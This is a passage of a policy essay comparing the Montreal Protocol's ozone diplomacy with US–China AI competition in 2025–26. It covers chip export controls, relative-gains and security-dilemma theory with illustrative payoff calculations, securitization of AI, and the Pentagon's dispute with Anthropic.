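The United States has also dropped or eased some limits on chip exports. In May 2025 the Commerce Department cancelled a Biden-era rule that would have capped chip exports to most countries, saying it would have stifled American innovation. The rule was due to take effect two days later. The administration also licenses sales to China of the H200, a second-tier chip made by the American company Nvidia. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few H200s because it is trying to build its own chip industry, which he thinks is many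 years behind.

A Chinese company that cannot buy the best chips may still be able to rent them in another country's data centre. In mid-November 2026 the US government issued a rule to stop companies from using remote computing to evade the existing controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). ("Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI.) ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that overseas data centres serving companies in China, Russia, Iran or Cuba must now identify their end users. Sellers also face extra licensing requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. The rule took effect immediately, in the week of Trump's next meeting with Xi.

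Officials have disagreed in public about how tightly to restrict China while keeping a trade truce. Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing, and said he understood both sides. Neither Bessent nor Trump was proposing to limit American AI.

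The American chip controls and the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions both deny goods to outsiders, but a country shut out of the CFC trade could regain access by joining the treaty and accepting the same limits as everyone else. The United States has not offered China access to the best American chips in exchange for accepting a limit on AI.

### China's goals and its proposals for world rules

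In its 2017 New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, China's government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. It has since put more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy. Araya and He (2024), in *US-China Multilateralism in the Age of Military AI*, judge that the United States has a strong lead in AI discovery but that China may come to dominate its industrial use. They cite a UN agency's finding that China has filed more than six times as many patent applications for generative AI as the United States, although the number of applications is weak evidence of the inventions' quality.

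The 2017 plan also calls for military–civil fusion, a Chinese policy of getting companies, universities and the armed forces to share technology. The Pentagon's 30-day rule has a similar aim, although American companies have more legal freedom to refuse. Generals in both countries would therefore have a reason to oppose a limit on civilian AI developers.

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan was released, Premier Li Qiang presented a Global AI Governance Action Plan at a conference in Shanghai. He also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Xi made a similar appeal at the White House in September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) quotes him as saying that countries should ensure AI's development "is always under human control". China has also criticised the American chip controls, which it says constrain its companies.

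China's speeches on AI are now closer than America's to the position the United States took on CFCs in 1987, but China's 2025 plan contains no cap that Chinese developers would have to meet. The plan calls for cooperation, shared technology and common standards. In 1986, by contrast, the United States proposed to cut its own companies' CFCs along with everyone else's, eventually by about 95 percent.

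Many in the West doubt China's motives anyway. Michaela Dodge, of the National Institute for Public Policy, and the physicist Michael Hochberg give two reasons why Beijing would want arms control for AI. The first is that it intends to cheat, since American courts would enforce a treaty at home and the Communist Party would make sure nobody enforced it in China. The second is that China is behind in advanced models and chips, so slowing everyone down would help it catch up. They also see the proposed organisation as a rival to the British and American institutes that test advanced models, with Beijing writing the rules. (That passage comes from a part of their article which, by their own account, Anthropic's model Claude largely wrote.)

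Their evidence that China means to cheat is indirect, consisting of China's conduct under trade agreements and German and Soviet violations of earlier arms treaties. China's record on ozone is mixed. It phased out legal production of CFCs, but illegal factories there were later caught making CFC-11. The second reason is more convincing, and Trump evidently believes it too. But a self-interested proposal can still be worth accepting, as the American one on ozone was. The Americans should worry more that China, if it favours a slowdown because it is behind, may lose interest once it catches up.

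### How the American position differs from 1987

| | Ozone, 1987 | AI, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| President | Chose the stronger schedule of cuts | Rejects a slowdown; accepts "some regulation" without details |
| Domestic law | Clean Air Act required the EPA to act | No AI-specific federal safety law |
| Congress | Senate voted 80 to 2 for deep cuts | No comprehensive AI law; several bills to tighten chip controls |
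| Companies | Main industry group open to a global limit on growth | Several leading developers want a coordinated slowdown; Nvidia's then chief, Jensen Huang, did not |
| Trade restrictions | Applied to countries outside the treaty | Apply to China whatever limits it accepts |

The difference in domestic law may matter most. American CFC makers faced controls at home with or without a treaty, so they had reason to want their competitors bound too. AI companies do not yet face that prospect. When the government banned the two Anthropic models in June, it had to use export-control law because it had no AI safety law. A treaty would therefore impose limits that most American developers could otherwise avoid.

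Limits on AI have more industry support than limits on CFCs had by 1987, when the CFC makers only partly supported them even though they could hope to sell the substitutes. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported Amodei's call, and Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella indicated that they agreed. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them into bankruptcy. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, suspects that the AI companies want rules that would keep out newer rivals, and that they fear lawsuits if their products enable a serious cyberattack. Both motives are plausible, but neither makes the companies' support less useful to a government that wanted a treaty.

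In 1987, the United States led by persuading other governments to accept limits on ozone-depleting chemicals that would also bind the United States. American officials would say they are also leading on AI, but leading now mostly means having better AI than anyone else, and a rule that bound the United States could get in the way of that.

### Whether Washington might change course

*The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a first dialogue on AI between the two governments, held while Trump was rejecting guardrails in public. At the September summit, Trump and Xi also agreed on a system for alerting each other to serious AI incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Bessent has said that both countries must reconcile competition with "the responsibilities of leadership",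 and that American companies need to keep their lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

The American position in 1987 was also unsettled until Reagan decided it less than three months before the signing, overruling most of the agencies involved on the deeper cut. Anyone judging American policy by Interior Secretary Hodel's remarks that spring would have expected a much weaker treaty. This is a good reason not to treat today's policy as permanent. But Reagan's advisers had already agreed on a freeze and were arguing about how far to go beyond it. Trump's advisers have not agreed on any limit, and the President is the main opponent of a slowdown.

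The Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026 and will take control in January. They will then be able to investigate the administration, bargain over its spending and block its nominees (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). The morning after the vote, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats might end up with 56 seats in the Senate and as many as 261 in the House, and that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. Hashim also judged that AI had decided few people's votes, except in some local races and ballot measures.

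Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats' midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that Trump keeps his veto. Overriding it takes two-thirds of each house. Even on Hashim's highest figures, the Democrats would need 11 Republican votes in the Senate and 29 in the House if everyone voted. Congress also cannot negotiate with China, because that is the President's job.

It is also unclear what the Democrats will want. *Democrats Have A Mandate. They Can't Repeat Congress's Tech Governance Failures* (Haven, 2026) notes that both parties have a history of giving way to the technology industry, which warns that regulation would weaken the economy and national security. Much of Congress has wanted the administration to be tougher on China. The House has passed a Republican's bill to extend export controls to remote access, and senators have proposed letting Congress review licences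 for selling advanced chips to China. A member who votes for domestic safety rules could easily still oppose any concession to China.

The new Congress could still recreate part of the pressure of 1987. If it came close to limiting American AI unilaterally, companies would have a stronger reason to want Chinese competitors under the same limits, and some might lobby the White House for an agreement. Local voters have already created some of this pressure by passing more than 30 ballot measures to restrict data centres, and Goldman Sachs warned that short-term moratoria might affect about 45 percent of the planned growth in American capacity. But a company that cannot build in Georgia may prefer to build abroad, which would not restrain China. Sarah Kreps, speaking to ABC News for *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), thinks that both governments want to avoid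 a catastrophe but that their emphasis on competition makes bold joint action very difficult.

### Whether middle powers could lead instead

Smaller countries helped start the ozone negotiations. Canada and the other founders of the Toronto Group were pressing for controls before the United States joined them. They could not have imposed controls on the large producers, but by the time the United States wanted a treaty, other governments had been discussing the idea for years.

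The Netherlands and South Korea tried something similar for military AI. China endorsed the call for responsible use from their 2023 summit in The Hague, but did not sign a separate American declaration announced there. China apparently found a broad appeal from two middle powers easier to accept than an American text. But it declined to endorse the more detailed document from the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, and neither China nor the United States signed the declaration from the third, in Spain in February 2026.

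Some middle powers have more to bargain with than the Toronto Group had. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that chipmakers everywhere need, so their governments could in principle supply them only to countries that accepted limits on AI. Withholding them from the United States would mean confronting an ally that both countries rely on for defence. Washington also has its own plans for the machines, and one Senate proposal would compel the Netherlands and Japan to match American restrictions on exports to Chinese chipmakers. Middle powers are therefore unlikely to force limits on either of the two largest AI powers, but they could draft an agreement in case Washington and Beijing come to want one.

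## Relative gains and the fear of falling behind

In September 2026, Trump said that a country in the lead does not open its AI to its rival. He was voicing a worry about what a rival gains, which political scientists had studied for decades. The fourth step of the argument combines this worry with a separate fear that the rival will cheat. One side may come out of an agreement weaker than the other even if both keep it fully, and an agreement on equal terms may ruin the side that keeps it if the other secretly does not.

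### Grieco's formula

In the 1980s Robert Axelrod, Robert Keohane and other scholars argued that states could cooperate even though no world government enforces their promises. They assumed that each state cares only about its own payoff. States that deal with each other repeatedly can punish cheating, and international institutions can help them do so.

Joseph Grieco (1988), in *Anarchy and the limits of cooperation*, replied that this left out part of the problem. Since nothing prevents one state from attacking another, a state must also consider what its partner might do with the partner's share of the gains. Grieco quoted the theorist Kenneth Waltz, who held that insecure states have to ask "Who will gain more?", because a state that gets twice as much as its partner might use the difference to damage or destroy it. Grieco called states "defensive positionalists" because he thought they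 all fear a gap that strengthens someone else, even if not all of them want to outdo others.

He expressed the idea in a formula:

U = V − k(W − V)

V is the state's gain from an agreement, W is its partner's gain, and k is how much the state cares about the gap between the two. U is the agreement's value to the state after accounting for that gap. If k is zero, the state cares only about its own gain.

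As an illustration, suppose that having no agreement is worth 0, so a state accepts any deal for which U is above 0. If an ozone-like agreement gives the state 10 and its rival 12, then U = 10 − 2k, and the state refuses only if k is above 5. If an AI-like agreement gives the state 10 and its rival 16, then U = 10 − 6k, and the state refuses once k is above about 1.67. A state with a k of 2 would therefore sign the ozone-like deal, which it values at 6, but reject the AI-like deal, which it values at −2, even though its own gain is 10 in both cases.

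The rival would gladly sign either deal because the gap favours it, so it might compensate the other state for agreeing. If k is 2, a transfer of just 0.4 units would bring the AI-like deal back to break-even, because each unit transferred narrows the gap by two.

States have made such payments, even to friends. Grieco notes that Italy and Ireland received special subsidies to join the European Monetary System. An earlier European plan for monetary union had broken down in the 1970s, partly because Britain, France, Ireland and Italy thought West Germany was gaining too much. The ozone fund also made a treaty more attractive to countries that would otherwise have borne costs for little return. A suitable payment for AI is harder to think of, because a rival could spend money on chips, and the stronger side would be reluctant to hand over chips or models instead.

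Lieshout (1992), in *Neo-institutional realism*, found two faults in Grieco's reasoning. One is that the formula allows deals that Grieco's description of it rules out. Grieco wrote that a state would turn down a deal if its partner gained more. But if the state gains 25, its partner gains 60 and k is 0.7, then U is 0.5, which is positive, so the state should sign.

Lieshout's other criticism, which matters more for AI, is that Grieco paid too little attention to what happens if there is no agreement. A state facing certain destruction by a common enemy will join an alliance even if its ally gains far more from it. A state that likes things as they are may refuse a deal even if it would gain more than its partner.

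Two governments may also disagree about what they would give up. A political science blog post, *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024), gives the example of the 1993 border agreement between China and India, which confirmed a line that China had largely imposed after 1962. China therefore kept what it held, and India got less than it wanted.

A freeze on advanced AI could look like a relative loss to both the United States and China. American officials might think their country's lead would grow without a freeze, while Chinese officials might think a freeze would make permanent a gap that China would otherwise close. The longer the freeze was meant to last, the more reason each side would have to hold out for better terms.

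### When a gap becomes a threat

Grieco expected k to be above zero even between allies, but larger between old adversaries and larger in security matters than in economic ones. He reports that Keohane expected concern about relative gains only where states compete for things that exist by comparison, such as status, and that Charles Lipson expected it only in security relationships.

In 1991 Robert Powell offered an explanation that does not need k. In Powell's model, states care only about their own gains, but a state that comes out ahead may be able to use its advantage to attack. When fighting could be worthwhile, the weaker state refuses an unequal deal because the deal may leave it badly harmed later. It can accept the deal if the losses from fighting would exceed anything a state could win, because the stronger state then cannot exploit its advantage by attacking. In terms of Grieco's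 formula, k rises when force becomes a usable option.

This helps explain why the Soviet Union could sign the ozone treaty during the Cold War. Each superpower had good reason to worry about the other's gains in general, but neither could use a healthier ozone layer to attack the other.

Powell's reasoning has mixed implications for AI. Nuclear weapons make a full-scale war between the United States and China ruinous for both, which should lower k. But a state with better AI might use it to read its rival's messages, disable its networks or win a limited war over Taiwan. The less a state stands to lose by using force in these ways, the more a gap in AI matters. A government could therefore refuse an agreement that left it behind in AI even if it were confident that its rival would never try to conquer it.

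In a 1993 exchange, *The Relative-Gains Problem for International Cooperation*, Grieco, Powell and Snidal debated each other's models. Grieco called Powell's model constructive but said it ignored other important reasons why states care about gaps.

Military strength can affect negotiations even when nobody fights. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that repeatedly choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Their arms also influence how they settle other disputes. They can agree to limit their military competition, but each must stay strong enough to deter an attack. If AI works like arms in this model, a state that fell behind might get worse terms on trade or disputed waters.

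### Two rivals or many

A gap in gains also matters less when there are many states. Suppose two states out of ten make a deal in which one gains 10 and the other gains 12. The state that gains less falls 2 behind its partner but moves 10 ahead of each of the other eight. If it refuses, its partner may make the deal with another state, and it will fall behind both. If there were only two states, the deal would not move it ahead of anyone.

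Snidal (1991), in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation*, showed that concern about relative gains impedes cooperation between two states, but does so less as more states are involved. Grieco objected that Snidal's assumptions avoided the realist argument instead of answering it. Still, the contrast between two states and many is relevant to AI. The ozone talks involved several large producers and dozens of other governments, whereas the United States and China are far ahead of everyone else in AI. Adding a hundred smaller countries to an AI agreement would do little to ease either one's fear of falling behind the other.

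Having few parties also has an advantage. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, an economic model of a pause in AI development, Gan (2026) says the small number of leading AI powers should make cooperation easier. Lieshout likewise thinks members of a small group are more likely to notice when one of them breaks its word. These views are compatible with Snidal's, because having only two parties makes cheating easier to spot but a gap between them more worrying.

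The number could also grow. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes in 37 countries working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could do most intellectual work as well as people. Most of these programmes were probably far behind the leaders. But if a pause let some of them catch up, Washington and Beijing would both have a reason to bring the countries running them into the agreement or to abandon it.

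### The security dilemma

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, explains that states can threaten each other without meaning to, because many of the things that make one state safer make others less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain, for example, needed a navy to protect its shipping, but that navy could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade. Those countries could not rely on Britain's peaceful intentions, since a later government might have different ones.

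Jervis argues that the security dilemma is milder when defending is easier than attacking and when defensive weapons look different from offensive ones. A fire extinguisher in a tank is plainly there to protect the crew. But an AI model that finds flaws in software can help its owner repair them or break into someone else's computers. An outsider cannot tell which the owner intends, so a state that built such a model purely for defence would still alarm its rival.

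Jervis uses two games to show how hard cooperation can be. In the Stag Hunt, which comes from Rousseau, a group of hunters can catch a stag if they all stay at their posts. Any of them can leave to chase a rabbit, but then the others get nothing. Everyone prefers stag to rabbit, so a hunter has reason to leave only if he fears someone else will.

Dasdan's account of the AI race is based on the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a single round of this game, each player does better by cheating whatever the other does, though both would be better off if both cooperated. Reassurance that a rival will cooperate can solve a Stag Hunt, but in a Prisoner's Dilemma it gives a player a better opportunity to cheat.

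### What it costs to be cheated

According to Jervis, fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated can wait to see what its rival does. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could ignore small wars and revolutions on the Continent. Austria had strong neighbours and feared that unrest would spread, so it claimed a right to interfere in other countries' affairs.

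The same difference divided Americans over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was strong enough to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead. Supporters thought catastrophe would be almost certain if the Soviets got the bomb first. People who disagree about pausing AI often disagree in the same way about how far a country could safely fall behind.

Charles Lipson contrasted economic and security agreements in 1984. States have no reliable way to enforce their promises in either. In a passage that Grieco quotes, Lipson wrote that "constraints on opportunism are weak." A country cheated in a trade agreement loses some business and can retaliate, but a single betrayal in a security agreement may ruin a country and leave it unable to retaliate.

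The more a state would lose if its rival cheated, the surer it must be that the rival will comply before it signs an agreement. Suppose a state gains 10 if its rival keeps the agreement and loses 10 if the rival cheats. It should sign as long as it thinks the chance of cheating is below 50 percent. If the loss is 990 instead, the chance must be below 1 percent, and few governments could be that sure about what a rival does in secret.

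Countries that kept to the ozone agreement lost little when others broke it. Illegal Chinese production of CFC-11 left no country weaker against China, and governments had time to respond. With AI, the harm would depend on how fast a rival that broke the agreement could pull ahead and what it could do with its lead.

In theory, states can sustain cooperation by threatening to retaliate, but only if they are patient, expect to keep dealing with each other indefinitely and can see what the others do. Dasdan thinks AI development does not meet these conditions. The second condition would fail if a government expected the race to end with a single winner, because there would be no later round in which to retaliate.

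Gan estimates how much time a cheated country might have to respond. In the main scenario, a rival starts six months behind the leader and initially gets about 81 percent of its progress from ideas that spread from the leader. The rival has less to learn from the leader as it catches up, so it needs 12 months to close the gap, even though the leader has stopped advancing. If the rival had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months.

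The time a rival needs to catch up also shrinks during the pause, because both countries keep adding chips. After two years, a rival that secretly resumed development would need less than six months to catch up, instead of 12. Gan takes many of these inputs from a hypothetical scenario, so the figures are not forecasts. But they suggest that a leader could stay ahead for a while even if a rival cheated, and that it would have less time if the rival had equal computing power.

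### If winning the race is dangerous

Rendall and colleagues challenge an assumption which the argument so far has made, that the winner of an AI race benefits from winning. They argue that a country that races risks being overtaken by its rival, ending up at war, and building a superintelligence that nobody can control.

The first two dangers are familiar from earlier arms races. Rendall and colleagues doubt that either the United States or China would attack a nuclear-armed rival over research that looked harmless. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis and might do so again if it thought its rival was about to gain a decisive advantage.

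Losing control is different because a superintelligence with the wrong goals may harm the country that builds it along with everyone else, whereas a country that builds a better bomb than its rival at least has the bomb. Rendall and colleagues argue that racing makes losing control more likely because building AI without regard for safety is faster and easier. A race leaves less time for safety research, draws money and staff away from it, and makes it harder for rivals to work on it together. If they are right, even a completely selfish state should prefer that nobody race. Katzke and Futerman's *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's *Against racing to AGI* (2025), both of which they cite, reach similar conclusions.

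The size of the danger determines how far this answers the worry about relative gains. In the illustration below, a state gains 20 from mutual restraint and 100 from building a superintelligence that stays under control. It loses 50 if its rival builds one that stays under control, and 400 if either state builds one and loses control of it. If both countries race, each has an even chance of winning.

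| What happens | Value if the risk of losing control is 5% | Value if the risk is 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 20 | 20 |
| The state races alone | 75 | −25 |
| Both race | 4 | −81 |
| The rival races alone | −68 | −138 |

At a risk of 5 percent, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma. The state does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would be better off if neither raced. At 25 percent it becomes a Stag Hunt, because the state would rather hold back together with its rival than race alone. This change also affects how much relative gains matter, since Snidal found that they do much less to prevent cooperation when the situation is not a Prisoner's Dilemma.

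The danger also changes the result of Grieco's formula, because the state's payoff without an agreement is no longer 0. Suppose a race would leave each country 30 units worse off. The earlier AI-like deal, which gave the state 10 and its rival 16, would then be worth signing for any k below about 6.67, rather than only below about 1.67.

But states may still enter a dangerous race. Even at a risk of 25 percent, if its rival races, the state in the table does better by racing (−81) than by holding back (−138). It should hold back only if it is more than about 56 percent sure that its rival will do the same. Holding back becomes the better choice whatever the rival does only if a second racer adds enough danger, which in this example means raising the risk from 25 percent with one racer to more than 38 percent with two.

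Gan's model also allows this outcome. In its main scenario, development at full speed carries a 75 percent risk of catastrophe, and both countries gain from pausing together. But a race between them is still an equilibrium, meaning neither would do better by stopping alone. The argument that racing is self-defeating therefore strongly supports an agreement, but gives each country less reason to stop without one.

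### Why leaders might race anyway

Jervis stresses that leaders act on how vulnerable they feel, which may differ from how vulnerable they are. Similarly, they act on how dangerous they believe AI is. Leaders who dismiss the danger, as Trump has done, see a race with a small risk and a large prize. The argument that both sides would lose an uncontrolled race will not persuade them if they do not expect to lose control.

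Rendall and colleagues think policymakers are likely to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction because nobody has seen one. Other leaders might accept that the danger is real and gamble anyway. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, whom Rendall and colleagues quote, recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". They fear that officials might accept a 10 percent or greater risk of losing control if the alternative was to fall behind. If a leader in the example put the loss from a rival's victory at 350 instead of 50, then at a 25 percent risk that leader would need to be about 79 percent sure that the rival would hold back before doing the same.

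Some people argue that racing is safer. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that a country with a healthy lead could give up part of it to spend more time on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that this argument assumes China would not attack first and that Washington would use its lead for safety. They also worry that an American monopoly could help a dictator take power at home. If Chinese models are as close behind as some estimates suggest, the United States has little lead time to give up.

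Even a leader who fears losing control of AI may believe that the other side does not share that fear. Chinese officials have heard Trump say that whoever wins AI wins, and could reasonably doubt that he would hold back. American officials may doubt that Xi's calls for human control are sincere.

Rendall and colleagues think China is not yet racing towards superintelligence. In support, they quote a scholar who traces the story of such a race almost entirely to people and organisations associated with the United States. Their evidence cannot rule out a secret Chinese programme. But if they are right, American talk of a race could prompt China to start the effort that such talk is meant to counter.

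A British army memorandum from 1903 shows that planners can overlook mutual restraint. It compared what would happen if Britain, Russia or both built railways to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan, and favoured building one. Jervis points out that it omitted the possibility that neither country would build.

Rendall and colleagues think the United States and China could work together on AI safety even if they agreed on nothing else. Whichever country reached superintelligence first would then be more likely to know how to control it, which would benefit the other too. In Gan's model, matched safety research also makes a pause more valuable and cheating less tempting. But a country that learns how to control stronger AI may feel freer to build it, so even joint safety research could raise the question of who gains more.

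## Framing AI as a security matter and ozone as an environmental one

Leaders act on how dangerous they believe AI is, and those beliefs depend partly on how other people describe the danger. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that people accept government measures they would normally reject, such as overriding rights or skipping the usual debate. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in *Security* (1998). In their account, someone with authority, such as a president or a general, declares that something people value will not survive unless the government acts. This is usually the state, but it can also be a way of life or the whole of humanity. The declaration succeeds only if its audience accepts it, and the audience may be a parliament, the courts or the public, depending on whose consent the speaker needs.

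An issue can be very dangerous without becoming a security matter in this sense. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year, and governments respond with speed limits and seat belts. Yet governments send fighter jets to meet an unidentified military aircraft that crosses a border, even though it may hurt nobody. Securitization theorists ask why people accept exceptional measures against the aircraft but not against cars, without claiming that the aircraft is more dangerous.

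*The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 25 statements about AI by government agencies, technical organisations and the media, found that some name an adversary and justify extraordinary measures, while others describe a risk and call for preventing it through ordinary regulation. The American debate about ozone was almost entirely of the second kind.

### How Americans argued about ozone

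The Domestic Policy Council's memorandum to Reagan in June 1987 treated ozone loss mainly as a matter of health, crops and cost. Its analysis included projected cancer deaths as far ahead as 2165. The memorandum had no classification marking and mentioned defence only in relation to supply. The State Department and the EPA led the work. George Shultz, the Secretary of State, publicly described the treaty as protecting "a critical global environmental resource", according to *Ozone Diplomacy in the Reagan Administration*.

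The best-known argument against the treaty was about health too. Interior Secretary Donald Hodel's supposed advice to wear hats and sunglasses became known as the "Ray-Ban" plan. The Washington Post's cartoonist, Herblock, mocked the plan in June 1987, joking that in case of nuclear war people could just dig a hole. Hodel always denied giving the advice, and the evidence that he did is weak and anecdotal.

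*Beyond Apocalypse*, published by E-International Relations, finds apocalyptic language in writing about both ozone loss and global warming, but says that exceptional political measures against environmental threats are rare. The measures against CFCs were strict but ordinary: production allowances, scientific reviews and trade rules.

Framing also mattered within environmental politics. In *Ozone Discourses* (1994), the political scientist Karen Litfin argued that the science had to be interpreted for officials, and that the people who did this helped make a precautionary treaty seem reasonable while much was still uncertain.

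Officials have some choice about which issues to treat as vital to the nation. *High vs. Low AGI* (2025) draws on a study by Casier of relations between the European Union and Russia, which found that the nature of an issue does not by itself determine whether politicians treat it as vital. Trade, energy and educational exchanges could stay cooperative while security relations turned hostile. American and Soviet officials similarly kept ozone separate from their military rivalry.

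### Two accounts of what AI threatens

With AI, two groups of people say that survival is at stake, but they disagree about whose survival and what threatens it.

| | Fear of a rival's lead | Fear of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Who gives the warning | Political leaders, defence officials, some technology companies | Researchers, some heads of AI companies |
| What is under threat | The nation | Humanity |
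| Where the threat comes from | A rival state, usually China | AI itself |
| Whom they must persuade | Their own legislature and public | The governments of all the leading AI countries |
| What they ask for | Faster development, export controls, secrecy | Shared limits, outside checks, a slowdown |

The political scientist Nathan Sears studied why warnings about humanity's survival so often fail to move governments. A memorial page, *Nathan A. Sears (1987-2023)*, reproduces the abstract of his dissertation, which covers atomic energy in the 1940s, the treaty banning biological weapons and AI since 2014. Sears argues that the great powers decide how to respond to such threats because no world government can declare an emergency on humanity's behalf. Their leaders may agree on strong measures if they think mainly of humanity, but if they think mainly of the nation, each state puts its own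 power first because it fears the other side more than the common danger.

Sears expected three conditions to decide whether leaders see a threat in national terms: how stable the balance of power is, which domestic groups have the influence to define the threat, and what the leaders themselves believe. In the United States today, these conditions mostly favour a national view. American officials worry that China is catching up, the Pentagon has great influence, and Trump sees AI as a contest to win. Influential domestic groups are less one-sided than they were, since several heads of AI companies now want a coordinated slowdown.

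Other scholars are less sure that rivalry explains the failures. Uchaev and Kvartalnov (2024), in *Obstacles to Macrosecuritization of Global Threats*, call the existing explanations ad hoc and unconvincing. They look instead at how people think about time, because accepting a warning of extinction means accepting that humanity's time may run out. Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, question whether Sears's proposals for protecting humanity would safeguard it or simply extend some people's power across the globe. A government asked to accept emergency limits on AI would want to know who would enforce them.

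### Who says there is a race

The idea of a race with China has had official support in Washington for some time. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended developing artificial general intelligence through a programme like the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. In August 2026 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, wrote of the need to speed up American innovation and "slow geopolitical rivals". Rendall and colleagues quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk, as tracing the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence almost entirely to American sources.

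Rendall and colleagues add that technology companies do much of the lobbying. They compare it with earlier cases in which groups exaggerated a foreign threat because they had privileged information and stood to gain from competition. A company that wants lighter regulation or cheaper electricity has a reason to say that China will win if the company doesn't get it. The claim may still be true, and some of the people who make it probably believe it.

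Jinghan Zeng argued in *Securitization of Artificial Intelligence in China* (2021) that China's government treats AI as a security matter to mobilise local governments, companies, intellectuals and the public, and that it can draw on old anxieties about technological backwardness. Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh could both be right, because a government can tell its people that AI is vital to the country's security without trying to be first to superintelligence. But American officials could take Chinese speeches about national strength as proof of the race they already expect.

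If officials call all competition in AI an arms race, a limit on any part of it sounds like disarmament. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to agree that competition in AI may include an arms race in military AI but is not an arms race as a whole, because AI has uses throughout the economy.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

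In early 2026 the US government applied a security label to Anthropic, an American AI company. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model Claude since 2024. The Pentagon cleared the company for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the two signed an agreement worth up to $200 million. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

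In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. The company dropped most of its remaining restrictions but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said Claude could not yet carry out autonomous warfare reliably and that the law had not caught up with what AI made possible in surveillance. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions, on the grounds that Claude was essential to national security.

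Anthropic refused. On 27 February, the day before the war with Iran began, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's products. He said the company was endangering American lives and trying to dictate how the military fights. About an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with Anthropic. The Pentagon gave itself up to six months to replace Claude.

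In one of the laws Hegseth invoked, Congress sought to protect sensitive military computer systems from sabotage by an "adversary." The Pentagon's instructions for that law mentioned foreign intelligence services, terrorists and other hostile elements. Hegseth used it against an American company after a contract dispute. In terms of securitization theory, the President and the Defense Secretary had declared a threat and taken exceptional measures, and the courts became an audience that could reject them.

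On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the federal court in San Francisco ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, denied it a fair process and misused the law. She found that Anthropic could not alter or shut down a model once the Pentagon had installed it. The government had also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are opaque. Its remaining claim was that Anthropic's criticism in the press had made the company untrustworthy.

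Lin also thought that officials had not behaved as if they feared sabotage. On 4 March the official who had just written the memorandum calling Anthropic hostile told Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a contract. In April, news outlets reported that the NSA and NASA had begun using Mythos, Anthropic's newest model.

On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, voted two to one to uphold a separate designation under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as finding "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that continued use of Claude in its systems was a national-security risk. According to Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority considered it the Secretary's job to balance the risks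 of a new technology.

The government's best argument is about who controls a weapon or a command system in wartime. An official said in a court declaration that Anthropic told the Pentagon in December 2025 it would have to call the company for permission to make an exception to one of the two conditions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling in Anthropic PBC*, argues that commanders cannot plan around a supplier that reserves control over lawful military uses. That would be a good reason to buy from another company, which Lin accepted the Pentagon was free to do, but it is a much weaker reason to stop a contractor from using Claude for work unrelated to the armed forces.

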